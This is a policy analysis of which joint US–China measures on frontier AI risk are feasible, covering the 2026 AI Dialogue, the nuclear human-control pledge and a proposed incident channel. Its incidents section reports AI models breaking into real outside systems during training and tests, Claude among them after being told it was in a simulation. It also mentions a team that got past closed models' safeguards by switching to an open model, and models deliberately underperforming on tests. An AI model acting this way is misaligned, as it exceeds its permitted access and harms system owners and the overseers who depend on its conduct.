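# Which joint US–China measures on frontier AI risk are feasible

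## What the two governments have said and agreed so far

The United States and China build most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They compete over the technology and the chips it runs on. Both governments also say they share some of its dangers. For example, a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen threatens people in both countries, wherever it was developed. In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) likewise argue for cooperation because an AI system developed in one country can have effects around the world.

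Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Those meetings produced official talks on AI (the AI Dialogue), a promise to set up a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and a spoken understanding about AI in military decisions. None of these restricts what either country may build.

### From Beijing to Washington

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, to discuss AI, and later that year the two countries agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Formal talks on AI risk then stopped for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on the May 2026 summit.

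Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Guo gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said talks on "AI protocols" would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. He counted the talks among the trip's three most important achievements and thought they could start within four to eight weeks.

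In late July the two sides were still settling dates for a September meeting, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which relied on Reuters. The talks took place on the weekend before Xi arrived in Washington, as part of trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel.

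Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. Trump said he was reluctant because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Even so, both governments published agreed outcomes as the visit ended.

### The September texts compared

The White House published the US text, a fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. China's State Council, its cabinet, published an English version of the Chinese outcomes on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quoted the AI passages of both.

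| | US text | Chinese text, official English |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

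The passages match so closely that the two teams very probably drafted them together. Both also refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments presumably count the September weekend as the first. The difference between "by" and "in" November matters only for checking whether the deadline has passed.

The two governments have a small but real disagreement over terminology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's statement that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Beijing continued to write "artificial intelligence". The harder problem is that neither text defines "incident". Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had made clear what kind of event would justify using the channel, or what each side would then tell the other.

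AI is the seventh of eight items in Xinhua's Chinese-language list, *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) ("China and the US reach an eight-point consensus on outcomes"). The item names no agency and sets no timetable beyond November. After the eight points, the list adds that the two militaries will sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which is separate from the AI channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the small steps were worthwhile.

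### November

Bessent gave a fuller US account of the AI Dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the talks should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also warned against illusions, because the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

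Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump and Xi still met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit.

The official Chinese account of that meeting is *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), a report by two Xinhua journalists, 杨 and 王 (2026). In it, Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and to keep AI always under human control. Trump proposes closer cooperation in agriculture, energy and "super intelligence". The report translates Trump's term literally but uses the ordinary word for AI in Xi's remarks. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, to carry out what the presidents had settled. They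 had not moved closer on regulation. In Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that rules could hamper innovation.

A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same sentence, he added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first commitment would cover even a targeting program on a single drone, while the second might cover only the opening of a campaign. The official Chinese account contains neither. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would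 work. For now, the only evidence of the agreement is one official's report of a conversation. Xi's general statement about human control is consistent with that report but does not confirm it.

It is unclear whether officials also held the exchange promised for November. 杨 and 王 mention no session of the AI Dialogue, but their account is of an hour-long meeting between the presidents and would not necessarily list what officials did elsewhere that month. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, which could mean a formal session or a few minutes of the presidents' own talk. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

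### Where the two agendas meet

Three worries turn up on both sides.

One risk is misuse by people outside any government. Bessent said in May that addressing it was the purpose of the talks. That same week, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), similarly warned that AI was giving non-state actors the power to carry out cyber and biological attacks. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* includes her remarks and those of several colleagues. None of them speaks for the Chinese government, though such scholars help to shape its internal debate.

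Another is human control, where the two governments use almost the same words about different things. Xi means control of the technology as a whole, and Chinese scholars often have in mind an AI system that escapes its operators. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank, warned that such a loss of control could set off nuclear, biological or financial crises. Bessent's clearest statement is about the use of force, where the worry is a machine acting without an order, so an agreement that addressed one government's concern would not address the other's.

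Another risk is that one government mistakes an accident for an attack by the other. An AI agent built in one country could malfunction and break into a power company in the other. The victim's government would see an intrusion from a rival's territory and have to decide quickly whether somebody had ordered it. Xiao raised this danger in May, and Bessent's wish to prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems reflects a similar concern. This is probably the easiest of the three risks to act on, because neither government gains from a war, or even retaliation, that it did not intend.

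Based on the overlap, Xiao recommended four narrow projects rather than a sweeping framework, which she called "unrealistic." The projects were technical exchanges on safety testing, exercises in which officials rehearse an AI crisis, work on common terminology, and a way to report incidents. Two are now on the official agenda, at least in outline.

### Where they part

China's government treats AI safety and AI development as parts of the same subject. Announcing the dialogue in May, Guo spoke of promoting the development of AI and improving its governance together, and CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) opens with nearly the same wording. In September, Chinese officials called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*,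 2026). So when the September texts promise an exchange on "risks and benefits", the word "benefits" is important to Beijing.

Beijing set out what it wants from the benefits side of AI in July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. It published an action plan that promised better access to computing power, more open-source development and help for countries disadvantaged by a global "intelligence divide", according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Beijing's address to the conference, printed in People's Daily (2026), also encouraged open source and called for a fair system of global AI governance.

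Both wishes conflict with American policy. Access to computing power depends on chips, and US export controls restrict the best ones. Open source is more awkward because it also conflicts with an aim the two governments share. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, including the non-state actors whom Bessent wants to keep away from powerful models. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of an AI governance centre at Fudan University, anticipated this dispute in May. She argued that AI security should not become an excuse for treating open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers as threats. She added that China would not accept being brought under risk-assessment frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

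Washington has its own priorities for the talks. Asia Times reported in July that intellectual property protection would be near the top of the summit agenda, alongside the risks of frontier models, but intellectual property is not among the eight points that Xinhua published. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. On that view, Chinese AI is part of the misuse problem. Several Chinese commentators whom Asia Times cited believed that the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was pulling ahead.

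The two governments also disagree about the forum. Cai held that global AI governance cannot be a closed club of a few technological powers and must include developing countries. Beijing has put effort into international meetings that Washington joins reluctantly because Trump dislikes global rules. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) traced this split through that year's conferences in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A measure that only the two governments can join therefore has a drawback for Beijing from the start, though a smaller one if the measure is modest and others can copy it later.

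MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose narrowing the talks to shared technical risks, such as cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. They would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to US models, and have the two sides exchange practices without negotiating over them. This seems the most likely way to keep the two sides talking, but it leaves out open-weight release, which may matter more than any other single decision to whether a dangerous model reaches a terrorist.

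### Who would do the work

The list of Chinese participants has been fairly stable. For the Geneva talks of 2024, the foreign ministry's head of North American affairs led a team from the Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, according to the Chinese readout published by Geopolitechs. All four government bodies on that team attended again when Chinese officials met British ones in May 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Sun Xiaobo, then head of the ministry's arms control department, chaired that meeting. By August 2026 he was the ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs, according to *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (Sun, 2026).

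The American side has changed more. In 2024 its two co-chairs came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and the Commerce Department also sent officials. In 2026 the most visible American official in the talks is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also runs trade negotiations with China. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, his usual counterpart on trade, sat in on the Shenzhen meeting.

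Treasuries and foreign ministries do not test AI models. In the United States, the main civilian tester in government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its staff can measure how much a model helps someone plan a cyberattack, but they cannot commit the United States to anything. Treasury Secretary Bessent can speak for the president but cannot judge whether a test is any good. This separation of testing expertise from the authority to make commitments is the expertise-authority gap.

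The gap matters once the talks turn to detail, as in Bessent's own example of exchanging practices for testing models before release. Some of what testers know is harmless to share, such as how to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming. Other knowledge is close to instructions for misuse, such as the exact questions that separate a model with real knowledge of pathogens from one that only sounds knowledgeable. It takes an expert to tell the two kinds apart, and somebody senior has to approve sharing either with a Chinese official. If only senior people attend, it is safest for them to read out prepared positions, while experts meeting without them may agree on a sound method that no ministry adopts.

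MacCarthy and Schonander attribute the stalling of the 2024 Geneva meeting to this problem, and they want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts. That would help the talks, but it would not change the fact that the US Commerce Department, which houses the testers, also writes the chip controls. A Chinese delegation meeting Commerce officials would find it hard to forget what the department did three days before Shenzhen.

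### Kinds of measure, and three tests

Proposals for cooperation differ in how much each government has to rely on the other. In a joint measure, the two governments act together under a common text or procedure, and each side's part loses most of its purpose if the other drops out. The incident channel is a joint measure because it works only if both governments take part. In a parallel measure, each government takes a step for its own reasons and tells the other about it, without making it conditional on the other's conduct. For example, Washington and Beijing could each test their own companies' models for biological misuse and describe their procedures to each other, and either could continue if the other stopped.

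A confidence-building measure is a modest step, such as a notice or a regular meeting, that lowers the chance of misreading the other side without limiting what either side may build. The term describes a step's purpose, so a joint measure can also be confidence-building, as the channel is. The AI Dialogue is also a confidence-building measure. The military understanding, if it exists in the form Bessent described, goes further because it would restrict how each side uses the technology.

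Three tests help to sort the feasible proposals from the rest.

Whether a measure needs verification, meaning a way for each side to check that the other is keeping its word, depends on how much one side would lose if the other cheated. Measures such as the incident channel can start without verification, even if trust is lacking, because the United States would lose very little if China received a warning and never sent one back. If the United States stopped training models above some level of capability and China secretly continued, the loss could be enormous, so measures such as a training limit have to wait until someone can check compliance.

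One test of a joint measure is whether it would survive a dispute over chips and export controls. The Shenzhen meeting took place three days after a new round of restrictions, which is mildly encouraging. But both presidents wanted that meeting for reasons that had little to do with AI, and a working group of officials lacks that protection. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military understanding, but in the same interview he discussed which Nvidia chips China may buy, and the close link between the two subjects is what makes them hard to separate. A measure is less likely to survive if it needs restricted technology to work, or if one government could suspend it to punish the other with little harm to itself.

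Any agreement meant to last beyond January 2029, when Trump's term ends, would have to survive a change of US administration. The record so far is poor, since the talks that began under Biden had no successor until Trump had been in office for more than a year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management in the September outcomes suggested an effort to make the stability between the two countries more durable. Whether a measure outlasts the two leaders depends on whether it has a written text, an office responsible for it and a routine that a new president would have to make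 an effort to cancel.

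## The pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This appears to be the only limit on the use of AI that both governments have put in writing. It predates the AI Dialogue and the incident channel, which are ways for the two governments to talk rather than limits on use.

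### What the two accounts contain

Each government issued its own summary of the meeting. The table compares the AI passages in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) with those in the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), an official English version of the Chinese account.

| | US account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
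| AI risks in general | The leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | Nothing |
| Cooperation | They affirmed the need to improve international cooperation and "promote AI for good for all" | They backed closer international cooperation and AI "for good and for all" |
| Nuclear weapons | They "affirmed" a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | They "stressed" a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
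| Military AI in general | They stressed the need to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing |

The two governments' sentences on nuclear weapons differ only in their opening verb. Both use "maintain", so both governments were describing a practice they already followed. Neither sentence mentions AI, so readers have to infer the connection from the surrounding sentences. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a short item from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, made the connection to AI explicit by adding "instead of AI" after "human control".

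The full Chinese-language Xinhua report, by the journalists 韩 and 杨, also includes the nuclear pledge but not the American sentence about developing military AI prudently, so translation does not explain the gaps on the Chinese side. The omission does not prove that Xi objected to that sentence. However, only the nuclear pledge can be quoted back to Beijing in its own words.

The Lima pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves out the rest of nuclear command and control, which comprises all the people, procedures and machines through which a state decides on and orders nuclear use. These include the satellites and radars that give early warning, the software and staff that advise on targets, and the communications that carry reports up and orders down. The pledge also doesn't define "human control", so a president who approves a recommendation in ninety seconds is formally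 in control of the decision, even without spending twenty minutes questioning the evidence as another president might.

### How AI could distort a decision that a human still makes

Suppose that two nuclear powers are already in a crisis, and that both have kept AI away from the launch order itself.

Trouble could start with early warning, if a program that sorts satellite and radar signals reports that some of them look like missiles. There has never been a real nuclear exchange to train it on, so its confidence rests on simulations. The other side may also be feeding it false signals. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), China has used recent war games to practise how to "break intelligence", in preparation for battles in which each side's AI tries to distort what the other's perceives.

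Next, the leader's advisers ask what the adversary intends. If analysts use a language model to summarise thousands of reports, the summary may include an invented detail or give weight to a forged video. The AI Frontiers essay notes that fabricated images have already misled heads of state, including those of nuclear powers.

Then somebody has to set out the options. Software that ranks targets or responses could put one option at the top and leave another off the list, and people tend to stay with the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the frantic early days and dropped them after they had time to argue.

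Traditional command systems gave leaders roughly 15 to 30 minutes to confirm an incoming missile strike and weigh a response. An AI Frontiers essay puts the time at under 10 minutes for boost-glide hypersonic weapons, which are detected late because they manoeuvre around sensors. The essay counts this as an effect of AI because the weapons rely on AI-enabled steering. With less time, it is harder for an officer to compare the program's alert with the raw data, and the leader has to take more on trust.

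An automated communications system could make things worse by delaying the message that the alarm was false. Both governments would still have complied with the wording of the Lima pledge, because a human would have weighed the evidence and given the order to launch.

No one knows how likely such a sequence is. Several things have to go wrong together, and a sceptical officer might stop it at any stage. But the example shows that the pledge, which guards against a machine launching weapons without permission, does not protect against a machine misleading the person who must authorise the launch.

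### The sceptical case

Some people think the first danger was never serious. In February 2026, newspapers reported on a King's College London study in which language models in simulated international crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. The AI Frontiers essay dismisses this kind of research as a poor guide to policy because it assumes that a government has handed the decision to a model or would follow a model's advice.

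The essay gives several reasons why no government will hand nuclear decisions to AI. An AI system trusted with them would have to resist every attempt by an enemy to manipulate its inputs, which has proved very difficult. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 already calls for a human in the loop. Leaders also do not want to give up the most important decision of their lives, especially in an authoritarian system. In China, only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, has the authority to order a launch.

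Armed forces also don't have much use for AI in nuclear decisions. They want it for finding and hitting moving targets quickly and repeatedly, as in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, while nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. That evidence is weaker than it looks, since a military that wanted such a system might well not advertise for it.

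The sceptics are probably right about delegation, but the second half of the essay argues that delegation is only part of the problem, because AI is also making humans more likely to start a nuclear war. Leaders' pride offers little protection against this. A leader who would never ask a chatbot whether to launch may still unknowingly read an assessment shaped by software.

The two halves are also in some tension. If warning times really are falling to a few minutes, a government that fears losing its leaders before they can respond has a new reason to automate its response. Political reluctance to automate may hold anyway, but it would be under more pressure than it is today, and a public promise to keep humans in control would make automating slightly harder politically.

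The essay recommends that governments stop pursuing "purely symbolic measures" and regulate the weapons that shorten decision time, beginning with hypersonic ones. That would do more for safety than the Lima sentence does but, unlike that sentence, it would require Washington and Beijing to give up something that both are building.

### An easy promise, or a hard-won one

According to MacCarthy and Schonander, each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. They say the two sides negotiated over the timing and context of the announcement, but not over whether to follow the policy. The agreement was therefore a parallel measure that the two presidents announced together.

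A month before the Lima meeting, the Biden administration wrote its own prohibition into a national security memo, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The evidence on the Chinese side is indirect, but a system that reserves the launch order for one man is unlikely to let a machine give it.

People close to the talks saw the result as more of an achievement. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024)). He called it an important first step in dealing with a long-term strategic risk, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024). GZERO Media considered it a big victory for Biden, after China had reportedly resisted any talks on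 nuclear arms for months. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* compared the two governments' accounts and described the nuclear sentence as the one notable development in an American text that otherwise largely repeated the previous year's.

Both descriptions can be true. China gave up nothing by keeping AI away from the launch order, but saying so jointly with the United States meant discussing nuclear weapons with a rival whose arsenal is about six times as large (roughly 3,700 warheads to 600, according to AI Frontiers). Beijing had been avoiding that discussion and made an exception to agree on this one sentence.

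The Lima pledge is good evidence that the two governments can announce a restraint they already practise, even in a sensitive field and after months of reluctance, but it does little to show that they would accept a restraint they do not want. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest it as a model for any understandings that come out of the AI Dialogue, which seems right as long as those understandings only cover restraints both governments already practise. The pledge was far narrower than the ban on military AI that press reports had predicted in 2023.

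### The wider claim made after Shenzhen

Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting would extend human control from nuclear weapons to military force in general. He gave one version of the understanding that covers any military decision and another that covers only major actions. According to AsiaOne, he gave a third in the same interview: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

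The Iran war shows how much these versions differ. US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in its first four weeks, with AI helping to track and sort them. If humans must be involved in any military decision, somebody has to take part in each of those strikes. If the rule covers only the launch of a major operation, one order on the first day would satisfy it, and software could pick every target afterwards. All three versions also require less than the Lima pledge did, because an officer who watches a screen while a system selects targets is involved but may not be in control.

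None of this appears in the written statements from Shenzhen. The official English account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), attributes the line that AI "always remains under human control" to Xi alone.

Xi's sentence in Shenzhen was not new either. He had already said at the White House in September that humans must keep control of AI technology, according to Xinhua's Chinese report. The list of agreed outcomes from that visit contains no pledge on military decisions (Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026)). It is therefore hard to read his words in Shenzhen as recording a new promise about the use of force.

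In Lima, too, only the American account included the sentence on military AI in general. Twice now, a US administration has reported a shared position on military AI beyond nuclear weapons that the Chinese text did not mention. Bessent may have heard general agreement and described it as more definite than it was, or Beijing may accept the principle but not want to be held to it in writing.

China has reasons for caution, since its military is working on AI-coordinated drone swarms and on networks that connect sensors and weapons across land, sea, air and space. Before the May summit, Wang (2026) warned in *Could military AI use be on the agenda when Chinese and US leaders meet* that the two sides might struggle to reach a consensus on military AI. The United States is also buying systems to make its forces faster. Human control is easiest to promise where AI is least useful, which is why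 nuclear launch came first. In conventional war, the promise would slow down the operations that both militaries want AI to speed up.

If the understanding is real, confirming it would take one sentence in both governments' accounts of the Miami summit in mid-December.

### Extending the pledge

Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, would instead build on the Lima consensus. He made his proposals, summarised in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in May 2026, so he still regarded the consensus as standing sixteen months after Biden left office.

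He would first extend the pledge to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and take it to the United Nations and other multilateral bodies. This looks feasible for the same reason the Lima pledge was. Most leaders with nuclear weapons presumably want to keep the decision to use them for themselves, so they would give up little by signing. It would also suit Beijing, which prefers multilateral forums. Russia's signature would matter most, given its nuclear threats in recent years. But however many countries signed, the pledge would still not cover early warning, targeting advice or communications.

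To address that gap, Sun also proposes that the two countries work out detailed, operational frameworks for assessing and controlling the risks, with red lines that both can accept. He does not propose a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, because he considers it unrealistic.

A ban on AI in nuclear weapons systems would require the two governments to agree on where ordinary software ends and AI begins, which is hard because these systems have contained automation for decades. It would also rule out uses that make war less likely, such as a program that helps an operator recognise a false alarm. It is more useful to decide which tasks AI may do and what a human must check before anyone acts on the result.

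The obstacle is secrecy, because a government that explains exactly how its warning system works also reveals how to deceive it. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines should wait until a gradual process has restored a minimum of trust, and that the next phase of talks cannot produce a mechanism for defining red lines on autonomous military escalation.

A more modest version might not have to wait. Each government could declare, for example, that its leader will never receive a warning of attack based on software alone, and that a trained officer will first compare any warning with a separate source. The declaration would not reveal any sensors or code. Neither side could check whether the other was complying, but each would have a strong reason to comply, because a country that mistakes a false alarm for a real attack may start a nuclear war and be destroyed in it.

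## A channel for warning each other of AI incidents

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents (the incident channel). By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that it was working. The nuclear pledge took little effort to put into practice, since both governments were already keeping it. The incident channel requires more, because officials at both ends have to staff it, use it in time and believe the messages they receive.

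### What the governments have settled

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September, and that the US proposal did not include chip export controls. Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. By the end of the week, both governments had listed the channel among their outcomes.

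The channel's scope is vaguer in the published texts than in the original proposal. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Bessent had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. The published texts drop the national security condition and refer only to "AI incidents" or "SI incidents". Read literally, those terms could include a chatbot giving bad tax advice, but the negotiators probably left the definition for later.

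Bessent has since added that each government would quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models. That leaves open what happens if China notices first that an American model is misbehaving, or if the model comes from a third country. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements also don't say who would staff the line or what either side should do after an alert. When Bessent listed the results of the Shenzhen meeting on 20 November, he talked about military decisions and chips, and AsiaOne's report of the interview doesn't mention the channel.

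### The incidents of 2026

In 2024, the case for a hotline rested on hypothetical accidents. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) described an American drone losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and a third country's AI system that starts accumulating money and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Real cases occurred in 2026, all involving models that reached external computer systems while their developers were training or testing them.

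In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed, according to EconoTimes.

That summer an OpenAI agent also got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that his team first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the attempt. Roytburg reported that the team then switched to an open Chinese model, which came from the company Z.ai, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

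Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed four more intrusions between 30 July and 9 September. In each case, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but it broke into a real outside system during the cybersecurity test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

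None of these incidents is known to have caused serious harm. But Australia is a US ally, and Hugging Face deals with American AI companies every day, so each had reason to believe its incident was an accident. A Chinese ministry that found an American model inside a health database would have much less reason to think so.

AI companies would usually be the first to know what happened in an incident, so it helps that some of them want a warning system. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Security Council for fast, shared incident reporting, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a global alert system.

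### The record of earlier lines

The two countries already have two main crisis lines, and the record of both is discouraging. The Beijing–Washington hotline dates from 1998, and the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries from 2008. Elmgren and Koh (2026), in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, list the failures:

- In 1999, after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American calls on the hotline went unanswered.
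- In 2001 the same thing happened after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island.
- In 2022 China left the defence link dormant when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It never formally suspended the link, but it cancelled related military talks in retaliation.
- In 2023 the link lay dormant again after a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States.

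Even when relations are good, setting up a call on the defence link takes 48 hours' notice.

The defence link has reportedly worked at least once. In late 2020 American officials learned that China's military feared a surprise attack. Ruhl writes that General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, reportedly used the link to tell his Chinese counterpart that none was coming.

Research on hotlines has found little evidence that they work. Governments keep most crisis messages secret, and as Ruhl points out, nobody can observe how a crisis would have gone without the hotline. Countries whose relations are improving are also more likely both to set up a hotline and to settle their crises peacefully, so a hotline can seem to have kept the peace when it had no effect. Even the Washington–Moscow hotline is not known to have been used in November 1983, when Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise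 was cover for an attack.

The usual argument for a hotline is that it would cost very little and would only have to work once. That is a good reason to build one, but it doesn't address China's record of leaving such calls unanswered. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is uncomfortably close to an AI accident. The United States said it had hit the embassy by mistake and tried to call to explain, but nobody on the Chinese side answered.

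It might help to send warnings in writing and address them to a technical duty officer. A written message arrives whether or not anyone answers, and reading it is a routine task for a duty officer, whereas taking a call from the American president during a crisis is a political act. Neither change would make the recipient believe the message, just as Beijing never accepted the American explanation for the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

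### Elmgren and Koh's design

After the May summit, Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published provisional recommendations for a channel. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property and "requires an urgent large-scale response". This definition excludes gradual problems, such as a decline in a model's performance.

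They set out seven principles.

| Principle | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Bilateral | Only the two leading AI powers take part, which keeps out other countries' agendas |
| Narrow and in regular use | Messages carry technical facts, and routine exchanges keep the line working between emergencies |
| Voluntary | Neither side takes on an enforceable duty or gains an advantage over the other |
| For shared risks | The line covers malfunctions, loss of control, theft or misuse by outsiders, and unintended effects across borders |
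| Formally recognised | Both governments invest in the line and provide for its renewal |
| Civilian | Agencies outside the armed forces run it, because military contacts are easily disrupted |
| Open to change | The scope and the membership can grow later |

The civilian principle makes sense after what happened to the defence link in 2022, but it only partly solves the problem, because the calls that went unanswered in 1999 and 2001 were on the hotline between the two capitals. The fourth principle is hard to apply because Elmgren and Koh would send clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels, and in the first hours the victim doesn't know whether an intrusion is hostile. The side whose model caused the incident therefore has to make contact first.

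One proposal is for the State Department to lead the American end of the channel, with technical knowledge from CAISI, the government's main civilian AI tester. The State Department already runs the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a director from the department and a senior military officer as deputy. An AI version could have a deputy from CAISI. At the Chinese end, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which oversees security assessments of AI models before release. Alternatively, the Cyberspace Administration could lead, which would connect the channel to technical experts more quickly.

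These pairings would put people who understand models next to people who can speak for their governments. But Bessent negotiated the channel alongside trade, and Elmgren and Koh's plan doesn't mention the Treasury. If his department kept control of the channel, a tariff dispute could easily disrupt it.

Elmgren and Koh also propose three tiers for when and how the two sides use the channel. Their preview doesn't describe the tiers, but it draws on a distinction made by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines information sharing as a continuous exchange of safety knowledge and incident reporting as formal notice to an authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. If the tiers follow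 the same distinction, the lowest would be routine exchange, the middle one notice of a particular event, and the highest some kind of contact during an emergency. Elmgren and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting", which sounds like something a regulator demands.

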